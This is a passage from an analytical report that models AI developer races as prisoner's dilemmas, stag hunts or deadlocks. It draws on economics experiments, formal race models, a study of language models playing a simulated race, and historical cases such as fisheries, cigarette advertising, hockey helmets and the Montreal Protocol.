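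Each group played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In the rounds with punishment, students saw what the others had given and could pay to assign them punishment points, each of which reduced the recipient's income by 10%. Being able to punish had a large effect, especially in groups whose members stayed together.

| | Average contribution without punishment | With punishment | Last round without | Last round with |
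|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

In the fixed groups, students who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average. If a student gives nothing while the other three give everything, free riding brings 12 extra tokens, but a punishment of that size takes away about 30, well above the threshold.

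Contributions jumped when the experimenters added punishment and dropped immediately when they removed it. In groups whose members changed every round, contributions fell from around 12 tokens to just under 2 within eight rounds. The fixed groups kept no visible habit of cooperation either. Without punishment, those that had already played ten rounds with it gave about 7.4 tokens a round, and those that had not yet experienced it gave about 7.6. If the payoffs still favour defection, a period of enforced cooperation may have no effect after the enforcement ends.

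The students did all the punishing themselves. The outside intervention only gave them the means, and it worked because many of them were willing to pay to punish others for no material gain. Players who cared only about money would never have punished anyone, since they knew which round was the last.

A fine can also increase the behaviour it is meant to discourage. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3, for parents more than ten minutes late to collect their children. Late pick-ups at those centres roughly doubled, and they did not fall back to their earlier level when the fine was dropped about three months later.

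Gneezy and Rustichini suggested that parents had begun to see lateness as something they could buy. Before the fine, consideration for the teachers had probably restrained many of them. In the running matrix, suppose that conscience or reputation lowers a racing company's payoff by 1.2, just enough to preserve restraint. If a fine of 0.5 replaces this penalty instead of adding to it, the total penalty falls below 1 and a race begins. Removing the fine does not restore the original penalty. A small fine can therefore be a harmful first step, particularly where informal restraint still works.

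### Imposing the push or letting the players choose it

Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, tested whether the same change in payoffs has a different effect when the players choose it. In the experiment, 276 Brown University students played in groups of four, with a random partner from the group each round. For ten rounds they played a prisoner's dilemma with T = 60, R = 50, P = 40 and S = 10. Cooperation fell from 32% in the first round to 7% in the tenth.

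The students then voted on whether to take 12 points from anyone who defected against a cooperator. A computer randomly either counted a group's votes or ignored them and made the choice itself. This allowed a comparison between people who had voted the same way and faced the same payoffs, but differed in whether their group had chosen those payoffs.

The fine lowered T from 60 to 48, just below R, which made mutual cooperation an equilibrium. Mutual defection also remained an equilibrium because the fine left P at 40, and a larger fine would not have changed that. A player did better by cooperating only if the partner was more than 94% likely to cooperate.

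In the next round, 72% of students cooperated where their group had voted for the fine, and 50% where the computer had imposed it. Without the fine, 18% and 15% cooperated. Part of the difference arose because groups that adopted the fine contained more people who wanted it. But among students who had voted for it, 82% cooperated when the vote decided and 58% when the computer did. Among those who had voted against it, the rates were 41% and 42%.

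Even an imposed fine therefore more than tripled cooperation, and the vote added to the effect. But neither group was close to the 94% cooperation rate that would have made cooperation the better choice. At 72%, a cooperator could expect about 39 points and a defector about 46. The vote made people more willing to cooperate even when defecting would have earned them more. That willingness helps at the start of a recovery but may not last.

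Voting also has a practical drawback, since 47% of the students voted to stay in the prisoner's dilemma. The fine could help them only if others then cooperated, so they had a reason to vote that way. A government that waits for rival developers to ask for a rule may wait a long time, even if the rule would make them all better off.

Evidence from other settings is mixed. *The Democracy Effect* confirmed the result in the same data with another statistical method, but found no such effect in a task where each person's pay depended only on their own work. Voting may matter mainly when people rely on each other. In an experiment on a shared resource, *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons* found no significant difference in outcomes between rules participants chose and rules the experimenters imposed.

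Letting people choose their own rules may matter more after enforcement ends. In *Synergistic effects of voting and enforcement on internalized motivation to cooperate*, DeCaro, Janssen and Lee had 40 groups harvest from a common pool. Some groups voted on their conservation rules and others had rules imposed on them, and members could fine each other in some groups of each kind. Groups that voted on their rules and enforced them cooperated most, and they kept cooperating voluntarily after the experimenters removed enforcement. Groups that enforced imposed rules cooperated least, and their cooperation declined further once enforcement stopped. The loss of cooperation in Fehr and Gächter's experiment therefore seems less inevitable, because the students in that experiment had no say in the rules.

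Players can also do without an outside authority. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) ran experiments in which people sharing a resource could talk, pay to sanction each other, or talk once and then sanction. Talk carries no penalty, so it should change nothing in a single prisoner's dilemma, but Ostrom reports in *Beyond Markets and States* that it reduced overharvesting and raised joint earnings in laboratory experiments. Fehr and Gächter point out that participants in the 1992 experiments stayed in the same groups, did not know when the game would end and could build reputations. Under these conditions, selfish players may also find cooperation worthwhile.

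### From students to companies

Participants in the bonus, punishment and voting experiments took home about $20 to $35. The thresholds rise in proportion to the payoffs, so if every payoff in the running matrix were a billion times larger, ending a race would still take twice the fine that would have prevented it. It is unclear whether companies would respond to a push near or below those thresholds as readily as students did.

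Students in Brandts and Cooper's experiment lost little by trying to cooperate, and they could try again in the next round. A student who raised their effort from 0 to 10 hours while the others did nothing lost about 10 cents, and one who raised it to 40 hours lost 40 cents. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff for good, so it has more reason to wait for another company to slow down first. The repeated games in the previous section support this, since far fewer participants cooperated in the experiment where they lost more by cooperating alone.

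Companies may also be less willing to punish at their own expense. Fehr and Gächter linked punishment to anger at free riders, and their students could act on that anger immediately with their own money. Executives get angry too, but they have to justify the cost to a board or investors. If companies are more calculating than students, the thresholds should predict their behavior better, and they should show less of the extra cooperation that students showed below the thresholds.

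The experimenters had authority that governments rarely have. When they announced a change, everyone believed it, and the software applied it without error or delay. Nobody could lobby against the fine or move to another laboratory. Suppose a government announces an expected fine of 2.5, but companies think there is only a 60% chance that it will enforce the rule. They will act as if the fine were 1.5, which is too little to end a race, even though 2.5 would have been enough if they had been sure of enforcement.

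Experiments lasting an hour or two also provide little evidence about the effects of delay. Brandts and Cooper found that ten additional rounds of failure made the higher bonus only slightly less effective. But their students could not make the commitments an AI company can make when it expects the race to continue, such as borrowing money, signing contracts or building data centres. A company that has made them may lose more by stopping alone than it would have lost at the outset. If such commitments lower S from 0 to −1, the expected fine needed to end the race rises from 2 to 3, while the fine that would have prevented it is still 1.

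## Which game AI developers are playing

The fines in the previous section were calculated for a prisoner's dilemma. If AI developers are in a stag hunt or a deadlock, the same method gives different answers. The table applies the method to the three sets of payoffs from the first section.

| Game | Expected fine that ends a race | Expected fine needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Above 2 | Above 1 |
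| Stag hunt | Above 2 | None |
| Deadlock | Above 3 | Above 2 |

The stag hunt is the only game in which an authority can abolish the fine once both companies hold back, or use reassurance instead of a fine from the start. In deadlock, the fine has to be larger, and the companies have good reason to oppose it.

Researchers disagree about which of these games AI developers face. In *Who's Driving?*, Young (2025) warns that development may become a prisoner's dilemma in which reckless acceleration is the dominant strategy. Young thinks shared safety work could reverse this if inspection is affordable and punishment is credible. Others describe a stag hunt, or a game that changes with the level of danger.

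### The first formal model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published as a journal article in 2016, presented the first formal model of an AI race. In the model, n teams compete to build a transformative AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability equal to that team's s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e measures the enmity between teams.

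Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if this is more than 1. With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams take full precautions, while five teams choose s = 0.4 and so run a 60% risk of disaster. Each of the five can then expect a payoff of 0.08, although each would get 0.2 if all took full precautions. Reassurance would not help them, because a team that expected full precautions from the others would gain by cutting its own. So with two teams there is nothing for an outsider to fix, and with five there is something close to a prisoner's dilemma. Less enmity also helps. If e falls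 from 1 to 0.5, the risk with five teams drops from 60% to 20%.

In this model, information about capabilities raises the risk of disaster. With two teams and the same μ and e, the risk is zero when nobody knows any capabilities, 33% when each team knows only its own, and 42% when everyone knows everyone's. With five teams, it is 60% in the first case and about 67% in the other two. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Adding teams usually raises the risk too. The one exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Extra teams can then make the race safer, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took more risks.

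These results are weaker evidence against inspecting AI companies than they seem, because the teams choose only once. They can use what they learn about a rival to decide how much risk to take, but they have no later round in which to retaliate. They also cannot slow down or stop, so somebody always builds the AI and the teams decide only how carefully to build it.

### Racing, pacing or both

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. If it goes above, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits,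 and the risk can grow with the gap between that firm's capability and the threshold. The model does not include a government.

Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at the lower rate β with its rival's. If both race, profits grow at α − β. If both *pace*, moving along the threshold at speed g, profits grow at g(α − β). Pacing together lowers each firm's profit growth by (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows down alone loses more growth, (1 − g)α, because its rival's capability keeps rising at full speed.

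Fudenberg and Koh compare these two costs with the *effective hazard*. This is the constant rate of disaster that would make a race starting from the threshold exactly as valuable to the firms as the real one, in which the danger may rise as the race goes on. They ask which behaviour can be an equilibrium when firms react only to the current state of the race, and they find three regions:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
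- If the hazard is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing in all circumstances is not.

In an example with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a hazard that is constant whenever capability is above the threshold, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The values below are multiples of a firm's initial rate of profit and assume that every firm's capability starts at the threshold.

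| Hazard | Value if both race | Value if both pace | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.40 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | Pacing only |

What follows about intervention is an inference from the model.

When the hazard is low, the firms are in deadlock, since each gets more from a joint race than from joint pacing. Threats of retaliation cannot sustain permanent pacing either, because a firm that races gets at least as much as it would from a joint race, whatever its rival does. An outsider who wants restraint has to change the payoffs and keep them changed. In the model, firms lose only their profits in a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms also counted the losses to society.

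The low-hazard region could be large, because joint pacing pays only if the hazard is at least as high as the growth rate the firms give up. If pacing reduced profit growth by 20 percentage points a year, the chance of disaster would have to be about 18% a year before profit-seeking firms preferred pacing. Executives presumably also care about surviving a catastrophe, so they may prefer pacing at a much lower hazard.

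At an intermediate hazard the firms are in a stag hunt, and a coordinating push should be enough. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a firm that is slightly ahead of its rival and level with the safety threshold. If it slows down and the rival paces after catching up, both are permanently safe. If the rival never stops racing, slowing down until the rival catches up is worth 0.3396 to the leader, compared with 0.3448 for racing straight away. That 1.5% difference is enough to keep the leader racing. A temporary subsidy of that size, or an agreed date on which both firms slow down, could persuade the leader to slow down, and the outsider could then withdraw.

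Only when safety is not too far behind does a high hazard lead the leader to slow down even against a rival that always races, so that intervention seems unnecessary. When two level firms are well above the threshold, they would lose growth and remain exposed to disaster while waiting for safety to catch up, so they race on. In the example with a hazard of 1.2, they will wait only about 0.19 units of time, during which racing would have raised their profits by about a fifth. If AI capabilities are already far ahead of safety, firms may need outside help to get back within reach of the threshold, but they would then stay there by themselves.

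Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, mainly because a firm that keeps to the threshold then gives up less growth. More patience also helps. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the gap, racing remains an equilibrium for some levels of risk even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, because a race then opens only a small gap and adds little danger. If instead even the smallest gap carried a fixed minimum hazard, sufficiently fast safety progress would rule racing out.

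None of the three regions is a prisoner's dilemma. Firms that prefer joint pacing can sustain it, because each sees the other speed up and can respond at once. Fudenberg and Koh also show that pacing becomes harder to sustain if firms can hide their internal capabilities for a time. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite about information. The main difference is that Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see. This suggests that inspection is most useful where rivals can still change course, and could do harm in a final sprint.

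### When a catastrophe would reach everyone

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay from August 2026, reaches the stag hunt by a simpler route. Two sides each choose whether to build superintelligent AI or to pause. Winning the race with an AI that stays under control is worth W, and losing to such an AI costs W. With probability q the winner loses control of its AI, and both sides lose D. If both pause, nothing happens and both get 0. If both build, each is equally likely to win. The four payoffs are then:

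- T = (1 − q)W − qD for building alone,
- R = 0 for pausing together,
- P = −qD for building together, because the chances of winning and losing cancel out,
- S = −(1 − q)W − qD for pausing alone.

P is always greater than S, so a side that expects its rival to build should build too. What matters is whether a side should build when it expects its rival to pause. Pausing is better if R is greater than T, which means qD > (1 − q)W, or

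q > W/(W + D).

Below this threshold the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it a stag hunt. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. The essay uses this result to dispute the commentator Hunter Ash's claim that deterrence fails unless the risk is well above 50%. His claim would be right only if a catastrophe were no worse than winning is good.

Mutual defection can be hard to escape even in a stag hunt. In the table, W = 10 and D = 90, and the last column shows how confident a side must be that its rival will pause for pausing to be its better choice.

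| q | T | R | P | S | Game | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 0 | −4.5 | −14 | Prisoner's dilemma | No amount is enough |
| 12% | −2 | 0 | −10.8 | −19.6 | Stag hunt | 81% |
| 20% | −10 | 0 | −18 | −26 | Stag hunt | 44% |

Just above the threshold, each side should cooperate only if it is almost certain that the other will too. When the risk reaches about 18%, a 50% chance that the other will cooperate is enough.

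The essay cites statements by the heads of AI companies as evidence that the real game is a stag hunt. Amodei and Elon Musk have put the probability of an AI takeover at 10% or more, Sam Altman has called it "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called it "probably non-negligible". If D = 9W, these estimates put the companies close to the threshold, where a small change in the assumptions changes which game they are playing.

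The threshold compares pausing together with building alone, so it does not depend on each side's odds of winning if both build. Those odds still affect the game in other ways. If one side has an 80% chance of winning, then at q = 5% it prefers a race to a joint pause and is in deadlock, while its rival is still in a prisoner's dilemma. At q = 20% both are in a stag hunt, but the favourite needs 56% confidence that its rival will pause, and the underdog needs only 24%. If losing meant a loss of 30 instead of 10, the threshold would stay at 10%, but at q = 20% each side would need 62% confidence instead of 44%, assuming equal odds. As the essay correctly points out, fear of losing doesn't turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does make a joint pause harder to start.

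The value of a joint pause matters more. If pausing forgoes benefits worth 5, such as new medical treatments, the threshold rises from 10% to 15%. If it gains 5, because a safer AI comes later, the threshold falls to 5%. One commenter on the essay noted that for the people in charge, fast progress could mean living almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age, so they might see any pause as a large loss. If a third developer would go ahead regardless, two rivals that pause get no more than a side that pauses alone.

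The essay also gives q the same value whether one side builds or both do, which is doubtful because a developer without a rival has time to be careful. Suppose the risk is 20% in a race but only 5% for a side that builds alone. T is then 5, so a joint pause is no longer an equilibrium. S is −14 and P is −18, so each side would rather stand aside than race, but would most like to build alone. This game is called *chicken*. If the risk in a race were 12% instead, P would be −10.8 and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again. The game is therefore a stag hunt only if building alone is dangerous, as well as racing.

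Finally, each side acts on its own estimate of q. Suppose A believes it is 20% and B believes it is 5%. As in the unequal case in the first section, B's preference for building is enough to keep both in the race. An outsider could make a joint pause possible by imposing an expected fine above 5 on B alone, or by convincing B that the risk is above 10%. Either way, A would also need to know that B had changed its mind. Shared evidence about danger could therefore partly replace a fine. Progress in safety can have the opposite effect. Lowering q from 12% to 5% makes a joint race less dangerous but turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

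*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about danger. In its model of a race with a near winner-takes-all prize, the catastrophe appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the choice between deploying and waiting. A larger catastrophe therefore deters nobody, and players deploy an AI they expect to be a net loss under a wider range of conditions. The same cancellation occurs in half of the essay's game. If the rival is going to build, a side chooses between P and S, which both contain −qD, so the size of the catastrophe is irrelevant. If the rival is going to pause, the side chooses between 0 and a gamble that contains −qD, so the size matters a great deal. Which conclusion applies depends on whether the players think a joint pause is possible. If everyone thinks the race is inevitable, warnings about catastrophe may do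 nothing to slow it, though they can support an agreement that rivals believe in.

### People and language models in a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs, each as a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. Two Safe players got 1 point each and two Unsafe players got 2 each, while an Unsafe player got 2.4 against a Safe player's 0.6.

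The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

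A single round of this game is a deadlock, since two Unsafe players do better than two Safe ones. Over the whole game, the risk of a setback can change that. Fernández Domingos and Han calculated the average payoffs for players who make the same choice in every round, with these results for each level of risk.

| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109 | 59 | 61 | 5 | Deadlock |
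| 60% | 49 | 59 | 27 | 5 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 12 | 59 | 7 | 5 | Stag hunt |

Between about 13% and 51% the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, but no group played it at that level of risk.

Players responded to the danger less than these payoffs suggest they should. After the first round, they chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. The researchers had predicted a difference between the two higher levels and found none. Yet a player choosing between always Safe and always Unsafe needs at least 68% confidence that the rival will be Safe for Safe to be the better choice at 60%, and only 3% confidence at 90%.

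One explanation is that players could cheat a little. In a nine-round race against a Safe rival, a single Unsafe choice is enough to win the whole prize, with only a 10% chance of a setback even when the maximum risk is 90%. If players can do this, always playing Safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three levels. This could matter for real agreements too, because companies that would never openly abandon a pact may still have a reason to cheat a little if a small lead decides who wins.

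The rival's previous choice was the best predictor of a player's choice. The odds of a player choosing Unsafe more than doubled after the rival had chosen it. The effect in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, has weaker support. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each extra step behind raised the odds of Unsafe by about a third, but this result was barely statistically significant and depended on controlling for the player's first choice. When both had chosen Unsafe, each extra step behind was instead estimated to lower those odds. The researchers examined these patterns only after their original predictions had failed. Because every player had a rival, the experiment cannot show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition.

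Also, only a winner can suffer a setback in this game, so a reckless rival can deprive a cautious player of the prize but do them no other harm. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether people would hold back if a catastrophe would harm them no matter who caused it. It does suggest that one player's unsafe choices make others more likely to choose unsafely, which makes the early moves in a race important.

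For *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the two models from Anthropic chose Unsafe 22% and 33% of the time, two small models from OpenAI 17% and 54%, and three from Google between 73% and 83%. People chose it 56% of the time. Individual people differed widely, while each model mostly kept to a narrow range of behaviour. The models also differed in how they responded to falling behind. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe nearly always when the risk was low and almost never when it was high.

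Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using the two small OpenAI models. One model chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and the other 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither rate rose or fell steadily as players were added. The payoffs also changed with the number of players, so the comparison is a weak test of Armstrong and colleagues' prediction that more competitors bring more danger.

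It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested a different, smaller model, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. Telling a model that its company had a risk-taking executive rather than a cautious one raised its rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. The results therefore depend heavily on prompts and are poor evidence about the game that companies face.

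### What would tell the games apart

Neither role-playing exercises nor the fact that real companies are racing can settle which game AI developers are playing. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions in which participants played governments and technology companies. Races generally emerged, and cooperation usually came only through intervention from above, such as nationalisation or a public-private partnership. This fits the claim that outsiders are necessary, but it also fits a stag hunt in which the players never learned to trust each other. The evidence is also limited to the recollections of the people who ran the sessions. Companies in the sessions often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it internally, which is a reason to look at what real companies do when restraint would set them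 back.

Companies' reactions to a proposed law with reliable enforcement could reveal whether they are in a deadlock, since a rule that binds everyone would hurt them in a deadlock but benefit them in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Their lobbying over the law's details is better evidence than a public statement, particularly if they support weak versions and oppose strong ones. This evidence is imperfect because a company might oppose a rule that is badly designed or support one that mainly hurts smaller competitors.

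The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt differ in what a company does when it is confident that its rivals are holding back. A short joint pause with inspectors in every company would create that situation. If companies kept to the pause even where breaking it carried no penalty, they would probably be in a stag hunt, although fear of later retaliation or damage to their reputation could produce the same behaviour. If they cheated whenever the inspectors left, reassurance alone would not be enough to sustain a pause. If the leading company slowed down without any agreement, using the room its lead gave it, that would be evidence that the race is in Fudenberg and Koh's high-hazard region.

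Regulators could also ask companies for the estimates behind their decisions. The two most useful would be the risk of catastrophe in a race and the risk if a company builds alone and takes its time. A high estimate for the race and a low one for building alone would suggest that the game is a prisoner's dilemma or chicken, however alarmed the company sounded. Companies might skew their answers if they knew how a regulator would use them, so estimates from internal documents written for other purposes would be more credible.

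AI developers may be playing different games in different decisions. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. If that is right, a common safety standard might spread by itself once enough companies adopted it, while limits on the speed of development would need lasting enforcement.

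A government that cannot tell a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt has some reason to prepare for a prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs at the start of this section, an expected fine of 2.1 ends the race in both games, though in a stag hunt the government would keep up enforcement longer than it needs to. Relying on reassurance would let the race continue if the game is a prisoner's dilemma. In deadlock, however, an expected fine of 2.1 is too small to end the race.

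## Past races that outside rules slowed or failed to slow

In each of the five cases below, rivals were already competing hard when someone changed the rules. The change had a lasting effect on many American fisheries, on helmet use in hockey and on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Cigarette advertising recovered within about five years of a ban, and the great navies resumed building battleships after fifteen years.

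### Fishing against the clock

Many fisheries limit the total catch for the year and close the season when the fleet reaches that limit. Each crew therefore races the others to catch as much as it can. By the early 1990s, fishing for Alaskan halibut had become a frantic and dangerous "derby".

Suppose two boats share a catch limit of 100 tonnes and land 50 each with ordinary engines. A bigger engine costs the value of 10 tonnes of fish. If only one boat buys it, that boat lands 70 tonnes and nets 60 after the cost, while the other lands 30. If both buy one, each lands 50 and nets 40. In the report's notation, T = 60, R = 50, P = 40 and S = 30, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Lowering the shared limit would protect the fish but wouldn't end the race. *Slowing the race to fish*, by Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, says an industry-wide limit can even make racing worse.

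*Catch shares* divide the limit in advance. If each boat owns the right to land 50 tonnes whenever it likes, a bigger engine costs 10 and brings in no extra fish, so the ordinary pace is better whatever the other boat does. The authority still has to check landings, because a crew can now gain by exceeding its quota.

Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017), in *Catch shares slow the race to fish*, tested this in 39 US fisheries. They matched each fishery with a similar one that did not adopt catch shares at the same time, and compared how the timing of their catches changed. On average, a fishery with catch shares took about one month longer to land 80% of its catch (Birkenbach, *Research highlight*). The matching helps rule out other explanations, such as a general change in the weather or in demand for fish.

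Seasons lengthened on average, but in a handful of fisheries they became shorter, mostly for cheaper species that crews caught alongside more valuable ones. Birkenbach suggests that crews with quotas for several species hurried through the cheap fish to leave more time for the expensive ones. Racing can also move between fisheries. During the two years when Pacific hake had catch shares and pollock did not, hake crews raced for pollock instead.

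If a government limited the total computing power for training AI but did not divide it among companies, each company would have a reason to grab its part first, as fishing crews do when they share a single catch limit. Dividing the total would remove that reason. But a fishing quota gives a crew nearly everything it was racing for, whereas a quota of computing power does not guarantee a company customers or a technical lead, so companies would still compete to get more out of the same computers.

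### A contest the firms wanted to end

Around 1970, six firms sold more than 99% of American cigarettes. According to Doron's *How Smoking Increased When TV Advertising of Cigarettes Was Banned*, they competed mostly through advertising because taxes and other costs left them little room to cut prices. A Philip Morris executive said that television advertising mainly moved smokers from one brand to another. Tobacco executives had an interest in saying so, but Gallet's *The effect of the 1971 advertising ban on behavior* (1999) also found no significant effect of advertising on total demand. If advertising only moved smokers between brands, the firms could all have saved money by stopping together.

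In July 1969, Joseph Cullman, speaking for the cigarette industry, told the Senate that the firms would withdraw their broadcast advertisements by September 1970 if Congress exempted the agreement from antitrust law. Congress instead banned the advertisements from January 1971. Six companies that ran radio stations and stood to lose the advertising income brought one of the court challenges to the ban, as Gasch (1971) recorded in *Capital Broadcasting Company v. Mitchell*.

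The firms had a second reason to welcome the ban. Stations that carried cigarette advertisements had to give free time, worth about $50 million a year, to anti-smoking messages, and the ban ended that obligation. While those messages were on the air, from 1968 to 1970, cigarette consumption per person fell by an average of 2.6% a year. In the next five years, total sales grew by an average of 2.5% a year, although some of that growth came from a larger population.

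It is less clear whether the ban ended the contest. Doron reports that the firms spent $80 million less on advertising in 1971 than in 1970, and that their spending stayed well below its earlier average for the next five years. Qi (2011), in *The Impact of Advertising Regulation on Industry*, also finds a sharp fall, but finds that spending then rose above its old level within five years. Qi had company records that were confidential until lawsuits made them public, so Qi's account of the rebound is probably the better one. The journal version, *The impact of advertising regulation on industry*, models competition between the firms and attributes 74% of the rebound to industry dynamics and 26% to learning. Gallet found that the firms had moved their spending from broadcasting to print.

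Economists disagree on how much the firms gained from the advertising ban. A 1968 investment report predicted that a ban would raise that year's earnings per share by about 25% at R. J. Reynolds and by more than 60% at two smaller firms. Motta shows that, in theory, a ban is more likely to raise profits when advertising does little to expand total demand. Lamdin (1999), in *Event Studies of Regulation and New Results*, examined how share prices responded to the ban and got results that conflicted with those of an earlier study. Wooster and Gallet (2005) estimate that anti-smoking policies from 1964 to 1971 cost the industry about $1.5 billion, but that figure also covers policies such as warning labels, so the firms could still have gained from the ban itself.

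Ending a contest can also hurt people outside it. Smaller cigarette firms once used health claims to take customers from larger ones, until federal regulators ended this rivalry. Regulation's *The Ghost of Cigarette Advertising Past* (1986) credits the rivalry with rapid improvements in cigarette design. Doron adds that the broadcast ban protected the six firms from newcomers, who could no longer advertise nationally on television.

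AI developers resemble the cigarette firms in some ways. A few large companies spend heavily because their rivals do, and agreeing among themselves to stop could break antitrust law. A rule that slowed them all could also protect them from new competitors. But better AI attracts new customers and makes new products possible, so slowing down together would cost developers much more than the cigarette firms lost when they all stopped advertising. AI developers will therefore probably be less eager for a ban than the cigarette firms were, unless they fear the dangers of racing.

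### Helmets after the rule

In 1969 the hockey player Teddy Green suffered a severe head injury from an opponent's stick. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, quotes a player who told *Newsweek* that he went without a helmet "because the other guys don't". The player added that if the league required helmets, everyone would wear one and nobody would mind. Green's teammate Don Awrey announced that he would start wearing a helmet whatever anybody said, but television viewers in Boston could see that he did not.

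EconPort's *Why do hockey players support helmet rules* presents helmet use in hockey as a prisoner's dilemma. A player without a helmet sees and hears slightly better and looks more intimidating, but if nobody wears one, these advantages cancel out and everyone is in more danger. Taipei Times (2005) reports that players almost always favour a helmet rule in secret ballots. This claim is well known, but the evidence for it is weaker than its fame suggests, since the *Newsweek* passage rests on one unnamed player's summary of what the others thought. Gray's *NHLers Oppose Mandatory Helmet Rule* notes that helmets met resistance and that the National Hockey League (NHL) did not require them until eleven years after Bill Masterton died from a head injury.

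The 1979 rule applied only to players who entered the league from then on. Players with earlier contracts could sign a waiver and play bareheaded. Only about 30% of players were still bareheaded in the 1978–79 season, according to Barry (2019), so the rule completed a change that had mostly happened without it. Ten years later only a handful of players were bareheaded, and the last one retired in 1997.

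In 1992 the league made helmets optional for everyone, hoping fans would recognise players more easily on television. If players had worn helmets only because of the rule, many should have taken them off. According to Barry (2016), only one did so in regular play, for no more than eleven games. The star Brett Hull played without one in an exhibition game but called it "too dangerous" for the regular season.

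By 1992, at least, the situation looked more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma, since players kept their helmets on when others did. This may be partly habit, because younger players had never played professionally without a helmet. The game had also changed. Harold Snepsts, one of the last players without a helmet, said opponents carried their sticks higher once visors became common. Other players' protection could therefore make it riskier to play bareheaded.

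The league had its own stake in the helmet rule. Its owners had been slow to require helmets because they thought recognisable players were easier to market, and they dropped the rule in 1992 for the same reason. A government that wants its own AI companies to win could likewise hesitate to restrain them, or remove a rule that was working.

An AI developer that slows down alone gives up an advantage, as does a hockey player who wears a helmet when his rivals do not. Lasting restraint is harder for AI developers, though, because rivals cannot see a developer's precautions the way they can see a helmet. A player without a helmet mainly endangers himself, while a developer that skips precautions may endanger others. The developer might also gain a lead that ends the competition for good, which a player cannot do with one good season.

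### Making it costly to stay outside

CFCs were cheap chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. By the mid-1980s, scientists had strong evidence that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. A country that banned them on its own would bear the whole cost while foreign producers kept selling them. In 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required richer members to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

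The treaty also required members to stop buying CFCs from non-members in 1990, and later to stop selling to them. Such restrictions become stronger as a treaty grows. Suppose ten similar countries all trade with each other, and each loses 3 by cutting CFCs and 1 for every trading partner that makes the opposite choice about joining. The first country to join loses 3 + 9 = 12, while a country that stays out with everyone else loses nothing. Once eight of the other nine are members, a country loses 3 + 1 = 4 by joining and 8 by staying out. In this example, joining is worthwhile when at least seven of the others have joined.

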